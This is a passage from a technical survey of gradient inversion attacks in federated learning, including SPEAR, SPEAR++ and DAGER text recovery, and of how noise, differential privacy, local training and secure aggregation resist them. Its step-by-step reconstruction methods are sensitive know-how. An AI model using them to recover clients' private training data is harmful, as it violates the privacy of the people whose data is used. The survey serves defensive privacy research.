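| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 0.283 | 0.491 | 0.610 | 0.614 |
| CIFAR-10, Cocktail Party | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.521 | 0.610 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, gradient matching | 0.182 | 0.368 | 0.687 | 0.720 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Cocktail Party | 0.082 | 0.164 | 0.232 | 0.388 |

The recovery is approximate, because real images are only roughly independent and a finite number of pixels gives only a rough estimate of how close a distribution is to normal. An ablation on 32 Tiny-ImageNet pictures also suggests that the statistical idea contributes little to the recovery. Removing the reward for non-normality raised LPIPS only from 0.081 to 0.092, while removing the smoothness term raised it to 0.368 and removing the penalty on similar weightings raised it to 0.546.

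The attack fails if the batch has more examples than the layer has neurons, because there are then too few mixtures to separate. It should also struggle with images that share a layout, such as aligned X-rays, since these are far from independent. It can't tell an image from its negative either, so the attacker has to look at both and choose. (The bias gradient would settle this, because the weights of a true unmixing must give exactly 1 when applied to it.)

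### Zeros in the error signals

*SPEAR* relies on the zeros that ReLU puts in the error signals. At initialisation, about half the entries in each column of $\Delta$ are zero. A mixture of two columns is zero only at neurons that are inactive for both examples, about a quarter of the total, except in rare cases where the two contributions cancel. In a mixture of ten columns, only about one entry in a thousand is zero. The true error signals can therefore be identified as the columns with the most zeros.

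The server starts from a factorisation $LR$ of the weight gradient, where $\Delta = LQ$. If $q_i$ is the $i$-th column of $Q$, then $Lq_i$ is the list of example $i$'s error signals. Now suppose example $i$ is inactive at all the neurons in some set $A$, and let $L_A$ be the corresponding rows of $L$. Then

$$L_A\, q_i = 0 .$$

If $A$ contains $B-1$ neurons and the other examples' error signals there are linearly independent, this equation determines $q_i$ up to a factor. The server doesn't know which sets have this property, so it guesses:

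1. **Factorise.** Compute $L$ and $R$ with a singular value decomposition. The rank gives $B$.
2. **Sample.** Choose $B-1$ neurons at random and take their rows of $L$.
3. **Solve.** Find the kernel of these rows, meaning the direction $q$ that gives zero when multiplied by each of them.
4. **Filter.** Compute $Lq$ and keep $q$ only if enough of the $m$ entries are zero. For 400 neurons, a threshold of 39.5% rejects a true direction less than once in 100,000 cases.
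5. **Select.** Repeat steps 2 to 4, discard duplicates, and choose the $B$ independent directions that give the most zeros.
6. **Scale.** Put these directions into a matrix $\bar Q$ and find the factors $s$ for which $L\bar Q s = \nabla_b\mathcal{L}$. This works because the columns of $\Delta$ add up to the bias gradient.
7. **Verify.** Compute the inputs $X = Q^{-1}R$ and pass them through the layer. Each error signal should be zero exactly where the reconstructed example leaves the neuron inactive. If some entries disagree, exchange directions for other candidates as long as the agreement improves, and otherwise continue sampling.

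Consider the earlier inputs $x_1 = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5)$, $x_2 = (0.6, 0, 0.9)$ and $x_3 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, with these averaged error signals:

| Neuron | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | (0.17, 0.05, 0.23) |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | (0.04, 0.10, 0.01) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | (0.21, 0.15, 0.24) |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | (0.08, 0.08, 0.14) |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | (0.06, −0.06, 0) |

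Every neuron is active for at least two examples, so peeling can't start. Because each input has three entries and the batch has three examples, the server can use the weight gradient as $L$ and the identity matrix as $R$.

If the server samples neurons 1 and 2, it gets the direction (−3, 1, 2), which has a zero dot product with both of their rows. Multiplying all five rows by this direction gives (0, 0, 0, 0.12, −0.24), which is 1.2 times the error signals of $x_1$. The zero at neuron 3 is the sign that this direction isolates one example, because the server imposed only the zeros at neurons 1 and 2. If it samples neurons 3 and 4 instead, it gets the direction (3, −17, 8) and the products (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0, 1.2), which have no zeros beyond the two it imposed.

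In a wider layer, other sets of neurons would also give the directions for $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are (1, 1, −2) and (6, 1, −4). The bias gradient would then give the scale factors 0.83, −0.83 and 0.67, and inverting the scaled matrix would recover all three inputs.

*SPEAR* uses no labels or knowledge of what the data look like. It needs enough zeros, so it fails for leaky ReLU, which lets every example contribute to every neuron. The rank conditions must also hold.

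### Why the cost doubles with each example

A given example leaves $B-1$ random neurons all inactive with probability $1/2^{B-1}$. Any of the $B$ examples will do, so about one try in $2^{B-1}/B$ yields a true direction. The server needs all $B$ directions, but it keeps finding ones it already has, like someone collecting stickers. The expected number of tries is roughly

$$2^{B-1}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1B\right).$$

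With an allowance for samples in which the other examples' error signals aren't independent, a batch of 24 takes about 41 million tries.

At $B = 20$, with a layer of 200 neurons, *SPEAR* recovered 99 of 100 batches from each of four image collections. ImageNet photographs of 720 × 720 pixels took 2.6 minutes per batch, the same as much smaller images of handwritten digits, because $Q$ is a 20 × 20 matrix in both cases.

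At $B = 24$, the success rate with 200 neurons fell to 63%, while the attack still recovered every batch from a layer of 2,000 neurons. The narrow layer required about 20 times as many tries, which would be roughly 800 million at this batch size, and the experiments stopped at two billion. Part of the difference comes from sampling without replacement. If an example leaves 100 of 200 neurons inactive, 23 neurons drawn at random without replacement are all inactive only about a quarter as often as 23 drawn with replacement.

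The method also works on deeper fully connected layers, where it recovers the layer's inputs rather than the original data. In an untrained six-layer network with 400 neurons per layer, the success rate at $B = 20$ was 100% for the first layer and 83% for the fifth, and the fifth took 70 minutes per batch. The later layers of an untrained network depend mostly on their biases and hardly on the data. After 5,000 training steps, the fifth layer took under a minute, with more than 95% success. Training therefore made this attack easier, which it did not do for many of the searches described earlier.

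The hybrid with gradient matching, which recovered all ten batches of 50, avoids most of the sampling. The server passes the approximate images from gradient matching through the layer. For each image, it selects the $3B$ neurons with the most negative values, which are probably inactive for the true image too, and samples only from those. With $B = 100$ and 2,000 neurons, this recovered six of ten Tiny-ImageNet batches. In the other four, it found more than 97 of the 100 directions, but even one wrong direction can affect every reconstructed image, because each depends on the inverse of the whole matrix.

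According to the paper, this effectively eliminates the exponential growth in computation. Ten batches are weak evidence for that, and the hybrid depends on a search that can fail. It also no longer works independently of prior knowledge, because gradient matching used the smoothness of images and, in these experiments, the true labels.

### Looking for zeros without random sampling

*SPEAR++* (2025) keeps the factorisation, the scaling and the verification but replaces the random sampling with optimisation. It treats the problem as sparsely used dictionary learning, which means explaining observed data as combinations of unknown building blocks, each using only some of the blocks. Here the rows of $L$ are the data and the rows of $Q^{-1}$ are the blocks. The zeros in $\Delta$ show which blocks each neuron leaves out.

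Counting the zeros in $Lq$ gives an optimiser no slope to follow, because a small change in $q$ usually doesn't alter the count. *SPEAR++* instead minimises the sum of absolute values,

$$\min_{\lVert q\rVert = 1} \lVert Lq \rVert_1 ,$$

after choosing $L$ so that $Lq$ always has length 1. Among lists of the same length, those with more zeros tend to have smaller sums. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.4.

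The server runs this search from up to a million random starting points. Many runs end at true directions, but others end at false minima, particularly when the layer is narrow relative to the batch size. *SPEAR*'s filters remove these false minima.

The table shows the share of 100 CIFAR-10 batches that the attack recovered, counting a batch as recovered if its average PSNR was above 90 dB. Both optimisers keep $q$ at length 1. Riemannian Adam adapts its step sizes, while projected gradient descent takes ordinary downhill steps and rescales $q$ after each one.

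| Neurons | $B$ | Riemannian Adam | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% | 25% |
| 200 | 25 | 77% | 0% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% | 77% |

With 4,000 neurons, an honest-but-curious server can recover 150 images exactly, without labels or any image prior. The drop to 7% at $B = 210$ comes from the optimiser rather than a lack of information, since projected gradient descent recovered 77% of such batches. The paper suggests that Riemannian Adam might do as well with more starting points.

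The gain over *SPEAR* comes mostly in wide layers. With 200 neurons, both methods start to struggle at around 25 images. The largest batches in the table with at least 95% success are 20 images for 200 neurons, 65 for 1,000 and 150 for 4,000, or 10%, 6.5% and 3.75% of the number of neurons. Doubling the width therefore seems to allow somewhat less than twice the batch size.

*SPEAR++* also concludes that its running time grows polynomially with $B$. The accuracy figures don't establish this, because they come from a fixed number of starting points and show that success drops sharply once $B$ is too large for the width. Beyond that limit, the number of starting points needed could grow exponentially.

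### A finite vocabulary

For text, the server can test every possible input. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) used this to recover text from the gradients of transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers. The server knows the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

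A self-attention layer multiplies the embeddings by several weight matrices. The gradient of each matrix mixes embeddings just as a fully connected layer's gradient mixes images, except that each token counts as a separate example. If the total number of tokens in the batch, $T$, is less than $d$ and the error signals have full rank, the gradient determines the span of the client's embeddings, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. A random list of $d$ numbers almost never lies in that span.

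This is the same membership test that the affine hull provides for photographs. An attacker can't test every possible photograph, but GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so the attacker can test each one at every position. In a batch of 32 sequences with 391 tokens, this left fewer than 300 candidates for the first token. Some were false, since real embeddings aren't random lists of numbers. Repeating the test at the second attention layer left exactly the 32 true ones.

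The server can also use the second layer to work out which tokens belong together. Suppose the sentences are "the cat sat" and "a dog ran". The first test finds "the" and "a" for the first position, "cat" and "dog" for the second, and "sat" and "ran" for the third. These can form eight sentences. In a decoder such as GPT-2, a token's input to the second layer depends only on that token and the ones before it. The server can therefore test "the cat", "the dog", "a cat" and "a dog", keep the two whose inputs to the second layer lie in that layer's span, and extend only those.

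The limit is the total number of tokens rather than the number of sentences. The table shows ROUGE-1, the percentage overlap in single words, for film reviews:

| Model | $d$ | $B = 16$ | $B = 32$ | $B = 64$ | $B = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMa-2 (7B) | 4,096 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

Once the token count reaches $d$, the span can fill the whole space, in which case every token passes the test. Larger models have longer embeddings, so they leak larger batches.

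*DAGER* fails at much smaller batch sizes on encoders such as BERT, where every token's input to the second layer depends on the entire sentence. The server can't build sentences one word at a time, so it has to test whole combinations, and *DAGER* stops after ten million. On the same reviews, ROUGE-1 fell from 100 for one sentence to 66.8 for four and 37.1 for eight. The gradient may well contain enough information to identify these sentences too, but there are too many combinations to test.

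### Coefficients that are only 0 or 1

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, connect batch recovery to the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography. The task in that problem is to find unknown numbers and their coefficients in a set of sums, given only the sums and the fact that each coefficient is 0 or 1. They write each error signal as the derivative with respect to the neuron's output, multiplied by 1 if the example activates the neuron and 0 if it doesn't.

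Suppose two images have brightness levels $a$ and $b$ at one pixel, and three neurons give the sums 3, 5 and 8. If every coefficient is 0 or 1, the only possible non-zero sums are $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, so the levels must be 3 and 5. Arbitrary coefficients would allow infinitely many answers.

The gradient has exactly this form only if an example's error signal is the same at every neuron it activates, because that shared value can then be absorbed into the input. In an ordinary network, the error signal differs from neuron to neuron, and the coefficients are real numbers. Li and colleagues describe a related problem that allows whole-number coefficients from 0 up to a fixed limit, but not arbitrary real ones.

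They give a running time of about $B^9$ for certain settings. Doubling the batch size would then multiply the running time by 512, which is far better than exponential growth but still prohibitive for large batches. They present this as evidence that large batches are hard to reconstruct, but the running time is for particular algorithms, and other methods may be faster. *SPEAR++* recovers batches of 150 from the same kind of layer.

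### Random weights and a very wide layer

*Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* recovers the inputs by splitting a sum of three-way tables, a method that relies on the inputs being linearly independent. With other quantities fixed, its error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{n/m}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in an input and $m$ is the number of neurons, so halving the bound takes four times as many neurons. The reconstruction approaches the true inputs as the layer gets wider but is not exact at any finite width.

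The theorem also limits the batch size to about $n^{1/4}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a small colour image with 3,072 entries, that is about 7. The hidden weights must be drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the proof sets all the output weights to the same value, unlike in ordinary initialisation. A server that chose such weights for the attack would be an active attacker. The main experiments used two artificial inputs and 5,000 neurons, so they test the theory rather than a realistic attack.

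The activation function must be sufficiently non-linear. With a linear activation, the gradient depends on the batch only through the vector $\sum_i r_i x_i$, where $r_i$ is the prediction error on example $i$. With a quadratic one, it depends only on the matrix $\sum_i r_i\, x_i x_i^{\top}$. Many different batches give the same sums, so no algorithm can separate the examples. ReLU works, but the method then needs four-way tables instead of three-way ones.

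### One dominant example per class

Eltaras and colleagues (2025) extend the ratio formula to batches by applying it to the last layer, once for each class. As in the one-layer classifier of Fowl and colleagues, this works if a single example dominates each class's gradient, but the division returns features instead of the image. The server then works back through the convolutional layers using weight constraints. This step requires an invertible activation function.

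They tested this on CIFAR-100 and recovered 8 of 8 images, 15 of 16, 24 of 32 and 32 of 48. Repeated labels could explain nearly all of the failures. If labels are random, batches of these sizes contain on average 7.5, 13.8, 23.4 and 29.9 images whose label occurs only once.

The assumption also weakens as $B$ approaches the number of classes. Suppose an untrained model gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01. In a batch of 48, the ratio for a label that occurs once gives its own image a weight of 1.90 and the other 47 a combined weight of −0.90. In a batch of 100 images with 100 different labels, every bias gradient in the last layer would be zero, so the ratio would be undefined.

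### Formulas and searches

Of these methods, only the one by Eltaras and colleagues is strictly closed-form. It consists of a fixed sequence of divisions and linear systems, but it is approximate and generally fails to recover images that share a label. The tensor method is also approximate, and it is nearly closed-form. It uses iterative numerical routines, as computing a singular value decomposition does, but it doesn't have to guess which neurons or examples belong together.

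*SPEAR*, *SPEAR++* and *DAGER* search for candidates by sampling, optimisation or enumeration, then test them with an exact algebraic check, so the server can recognise success without seeing the data. Hidden subset sums also allow an exact check, since anyone can test a proposed answer by adding up the numbers. The known solvers search for answers with lattice algorithms, which work with whole-number combinations of vectors. The *Cocktail Party Attack* also searches, but it has no exact check, because a true image needn't have the best score for smoothness and non-normality.

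Zhu and Blaschko's question of whether batches can be reconstructed analytically therefore has only a partial answer. Many batches can be recovered exactly, but there is still no general formula for recovering a batch the way one division recovers a single example.

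## What noise, local training and secure aggregation change

The exact methods described so far start from a noiseless gradient that one client computed at parameters the server knows. But the client can add noise to that gradient, or train for several steps before sending an update. A group of clients can also use cryptography so that the server sees only the sum of their updates. Each measure disrupts different attacks.

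### Noise in a ratio

Suppose a client adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ to every entry of the gradient of a single example. If $e_j$ is the noise in neuron $j$'s weight gradient and $f_j$ the noise in its bias gradient, the ratio formula returns

$$\frac{\delta_j x + e_j}{\delta_j + f_j} \approx x + \frac{e_j - f_j x}{\delta_j},$$

as long as $f_j$ is small compared with $\delta_j$. The division magnifies both kinds of noise by $1/\delta_j$, so neurons with small error signals are the least reliable. Noise in the weight gradient looks like speckle. Noise in the bias gradient rescales the whole image, making it brighter or darker.

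Each neuron with a non-zero error signal provides another noisy copy of the input, but simply averaging the copies is unreliable. Sometimes $f_j$ nearly cancels $\delta_j$, and the resulting huge error can dominate the average. (With normal noise, the ratio doesn't even have a finite mean.) Weighting each copy by its squared bias gradient, as Bouros and Liavas do, almost removes such copies. The remaining error is roughly

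$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}} .$$

With 100 neurons, error signals of 0.01 and $s = 0.001$, each copy is off by about 0.1 and their weighted average by about 0.01.

For a batch, each neuron gives a different mixture of the examples, so averaging the mixtures doesn't isolate one example. Noise also gives the weight gradient full rank, so instead of $B$ non-zero singular values, the server finds up to $B$ above a noise floor of about $s(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)$. For 200 neurons, 3,072 inputs and $s = 0.0001$, the floor is about 0.007. Noise hides examples whose contributions are well below this floor, so those with small gradients disappear first.

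### Differential privacy and the limit on algebraic recovery

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect what an observer sees. A randomised algorithm $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \nu .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\nu$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The standard training method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to length at most $C$, then adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The noise protects the client from the server only if the client adds it before sending anything. Noise the server adds later protects only against people who see the resulting model.

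Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, study how well an algebraic attack can do against DP-SGD if the server knows nothing about the data except their dimensions. Their server is active and replaces the network with a single linear output $w \cdot x$, which also serves as the loss. The gradient for $w$ is then $x$ itself, so the server doesn't have to divide. After clipping and noise, it receives

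$$\hat x = \beta x + \xi, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert x \rVert}\right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

Each entry of $\hat x$ is a sample from a normal distribution whose mean is the pixel value, shrunk by clipping. Recovering the image has become a problem of estimating means. If the client sends $T$ such gradients of the same image, the server can average them, which gives

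$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}] \ge \frac{\sigma^2 C^2}{T} .$$

With $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, one gradient gives an expected error of at least 0.0001, which limits the PSNR to 40 dB. With $\sigma = 1$, the limit is 0 dB for one gradient, 10 dB for ten and 50 dB for 100,000. To keep the limit constant over $T$ gradients, the client must increase $\sigma$ in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

This bound doesn't apply to every attack. A plain grey image always scores at least 6 dB, so an attacker who knows only the range of pixel values can beat the 0 dB limit. The bound can also make a well-protected image look exposed. With $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 0.01$, the limit is again 40 dB, but only because clipping shrinks the image along with the noise. Ziller and colleagues therefore also bound the correlation between image and reconstruction, which ignores brightness and contrast. For one gradient, its expected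 value is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n\sigma^2}},$$

whatever $C$ is. For 1,000 pixels, that is 0.953 with $\sigma = 0.01$ and 0.032 with $\sigma = 1$.

Averaging over neurons doesn't get around this limit, because a wider layer provides more copies of the input but each copy is weaker relative to the noise. In a fully connected layer, the weighted average has an error of about $\sigma C / \lVert\delta\rVert$, and clipping ensures that $\lVert\delta\rVert \lVert x\rVert \le C$. The error is therefore at least about $\sigma \lVert x \rVert$, however many neurons the layer has.

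An attacker with a shortlist is much harder to stop. Suppose the server knows that the client's image is one of ten equally likely candidates. With $\sigma = 1$, its chance of picking the right one is at most 38.9% after one gradient and at most 97.0% after ten. For a server without a shortlist, the correlation after ten gradients is still at most 0.10 for a 1,000-pixel image.

Real attackers usually fall between these extremes. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* warns that assuming no prior knowledge may be too optimistic for images, and Ziller and colleagues agree that a generator trained to remove noise could substantially improve recovery. But attacks can fall well short of the theoretical limits. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) reports an attack on census survey data that inferred people's sex with 65% success, when the bound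 allowed 84%. That test didn't involve gradient inversion.

### How the batch attacks cope with noise

Clipping alone doesn't stop *SPEAR*. Clipping multiplies each example's weight and bias gradients by the same unknown factor, and the attack treats that factor as part of the error signals. Without noise, the reconstructions averaged about 118 dB for every clipping length tested.

Noise is more of a problem because *SPEAR* looks for exact zeros in the error signals. The version for noisy gradients accepts values near zero and samples $B+1$ neurons at a time instead of $B-1$. The extra equations make each direction more accurate, but a true direction requires two more zeros, so it is found about a quarter as often. On batches of 20 Tiny-ImageNet images, a noise level of 0.000005 reduced the average to about 41 dB. At 0.0001, roughly the size of a typical gradient entry in the attacked layer,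 the attack still averaged about 29 dB and succeeded on 95–99% of batches. Gradient matching scored 29.3 dB on gradients without noise.

*SPEAR++* averaged 31.9 dB at the same noise level and batch size, but recovered only 75% of batches, where a batch counts as recovered if it exceeds 25 dB. The paper says these results match *SPEAR*'s, but only the image quality does. For 150 images and 4,000 neurons, *SPEAR++* recovered 88% of batches with noise of 0.000001, about a tenth of a typical gradient entry.

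None of these noise levels gives meaningful differential privacy. For a batch of 20 and $C = 1$, noise of 0.0001 in the averaged gradient corresponds to a noise multiplier of about 0.002. At that level, the bound by Ziller and colleagues allows a correlation of about 0.98 for a Tiny-ImageNet image, so the attack's success is unsurprising. With a multiplier of 1, the limit would be 0.009. The experiments therefore show that a little noise is a poor defence, but they don't show that these attacks defeat differential privacy.

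Noise should affect the subspace method of Bouros and Liavas differently. The affine version depends on the weighting described above because it divides by bias gradients, while the linear version avoids the division. The hard constraint is riskier than the soft one because noise can tilt the estimated hull away from the true images, and only the soft constraint lets the rest of the gradient correct this error. Combining several layers may also help. Bouros and Liavas describe TIGER, an attack on text, as more robust to noise because it uses subspaces from several transformer layers.

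### Several local steps

In federated averaging, the update is a sum of gradients at different parameters, and the server knows only the first set. This disrupts R-GAP and peeling, which use the known weights to compute error signals. But it doesn't disrupt the ratio formula in the first layer. For a client with one example, the input stays the same at every step, so

$$\frac{\sum_s \delta_j^{(s)} x^{\top}}{\sum_s \delta_j^{(s)}} = x^{\top},$$

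provided that the denominator isn't zero. If a neuron's error signal is 0.5 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, the server simply divides $0.8\,x$ by 0.8. The learning rate cancels too. In deeper layers, the input changes as the earlier weights change, so the division returns a mixture of the versions from different steps.

The same reasoning applies to batches. If the client uses all its data in every step, the first layer's total weight gradient is $\left(\sum_s \Delta^{(s)}\right) X$, which still has rank at most $B$. If it uses mini-batches, the examples left out of a step just contribute zeros, and $B$ is the number of different examples used in the whole update. For *SPEAR* and *SPEAR++*, the difficulty is that a summed error signal is reliably zero only where the example leaves the neuron inactive at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, these patterns stayed similar enough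 for both attacks to work:

| Attack | $B$ | Neurons | Local steps | Average PSNR | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR* | 20 | 200 | 1 | 97.8 dB | 97% |
| *SPEAR* | 20 | 200 | 50 | 104.9 dB | 90% |
| *SPEAR* | 20 | 200 | 80, in mini-batches of 5 | 106.7 dB | 97% |
| *SPEAR++* | 20 | 200 | 12, in mini-batches of 5 | 67.8 dB | 75% |
| *SPEAR++* | 150 | 4,000 | 75, in mini-batches of 30 | 63.7 dB | 92% |

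The rows aren't directly comparable because the two attacks used different images and criteria for success. *SPEAR* still recovered 95% of batches with five steps and a learning rate of 0.1.

When a client trains for several steps before sending its update, a server using gradient matching has to simulate that training. The server takes the same number of steps on its dummy data, compares the total change in the parameters with the client's, and differentiates through all the steps to improve the data. It needs to know the learning rate and the number of steps, although Geiping and colleagues point out that it could find the number of steps by trial and error if that number is small.

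One attack reconstructed a single image after up to 100 local steps on an untrained convolutional network, with no loss of quality. But the learning rate was only 0.0001, so the parameters probably changed little and the 100 gradients were nearly the same. In tests with five steps, the attack failed only at a learning rate of 0.1, which would have made training diverge.

For eight CIFAR-10 images, one step on the full batch gave 16.49 dB and five steps gave 16.58 dB. Splitting the images into four mini-batches of two reduced the score to 14.66 dB. One possible reason is that the server doesn't know which images the client used together. There are 2,520 ways to divide eight images into a sequence of four pairs, and about $10^{17}$ if the client reshuffles them for each of five passes.

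### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of many clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. If their true values are 3 and −1 and the random number is 57, the server receives 60 and −58. These add up to the correct total, 2, but neither message reveals a client's value. Real protocols do this for every entry of the update and handle clients that drop out.

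If every client sends one gradient at the same parameters, the aggregate is equivalent to the gradient of one large batch, where $B$ counts the examples of all clients. With 100 clients and 20 images each, $B = 2{,}000$. A layer of 1,000 neurons has a gradient of rank at most 1,000, so the server cannot read $B$ from the rank or determine the whole hull, and the factorisation behind *SPEAR* no longer applies. Even a layer of 4,000 neurons would probably not be enough, because *SPEAR++* already had trouble with 210 images at that width.

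Attacks based on isolation, including peeling, also miss most examples, because few neurons respond to just one of the 2,000. Gradient matching gets harder, since each image contributes only about 1/2,000 of the average. Even if the server recovers an image, it may not know which client the image came from.

But none of this guarantees that the training data stays private. An unusual example can still activate a neuron alone or have a much larger gradient than the others. A server that controls all but one of the clients can subtract their updates from the total and recover the last client's update exactly. An active server can sometimes isolate one client's first-layer gradient by sending the other clients a model whose first-layer neurons are all inactive, so that they contribute nothing to that layer's gradient. It can also use a single narrow bin, which works at any batch size.

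### Whether averaging is enough

*SPEAR* suggests that secure aggregation over many clients could protect data by making reconstruction computationally intractable. In experiments on modern convolutional networks, many attacks fail even on small batches, which supports a similar view. But better attacks can remove this kind of protection, as *SPEAR++* did for batches of up to 150 images.

Geiping and colleagues conclude that only provable differential privacy can guarantee security, possibly even for large batches. Ziller and colleagues add that a server that designs the model can, in principle, give each example its own parameters, so averaging wouldn't mix the examples. They therefore recommend judging a defence by how well it protects a single example. Another way to judge a defence without relying on current attacks is to prove how much any attack could recover. *Data Reconstruction Attacks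 and Defenses* does this for two-layer networks. It derives lower limits on the reconstruction error under several defences, and gives reconstruction algorithms whose error grows at the same rate as those limits.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Geiping and colleagues call the loss significant and note that it gives companies an incentive to use basic federated learning instead. The loss is largest for small batches, because DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by $B$. For a model with a million parameters and $\sigma = 1$, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about $1{,}000\,C/B$, while the gradient itself has a length of at most $C$. The noise is therefore at least 50 times as long as the gradient with 20 examples, but can be as little as a tenth as long with 10,000.

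Large batches therefore make differential privacy more practical, and secure aggregation creates large batches even when each client has little data. It also lets clients divide the required noise among themselves. If 100 clients each add independent noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation, the sum has the right amount, because the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of clients. Without secure aggregation, each client would have to add the full amount, and the sum would have ten times the required standard deviation. Dividing the noise works only if enough clients add their part, so a protocol has to allow for clients that drop out or cooperate with the server.
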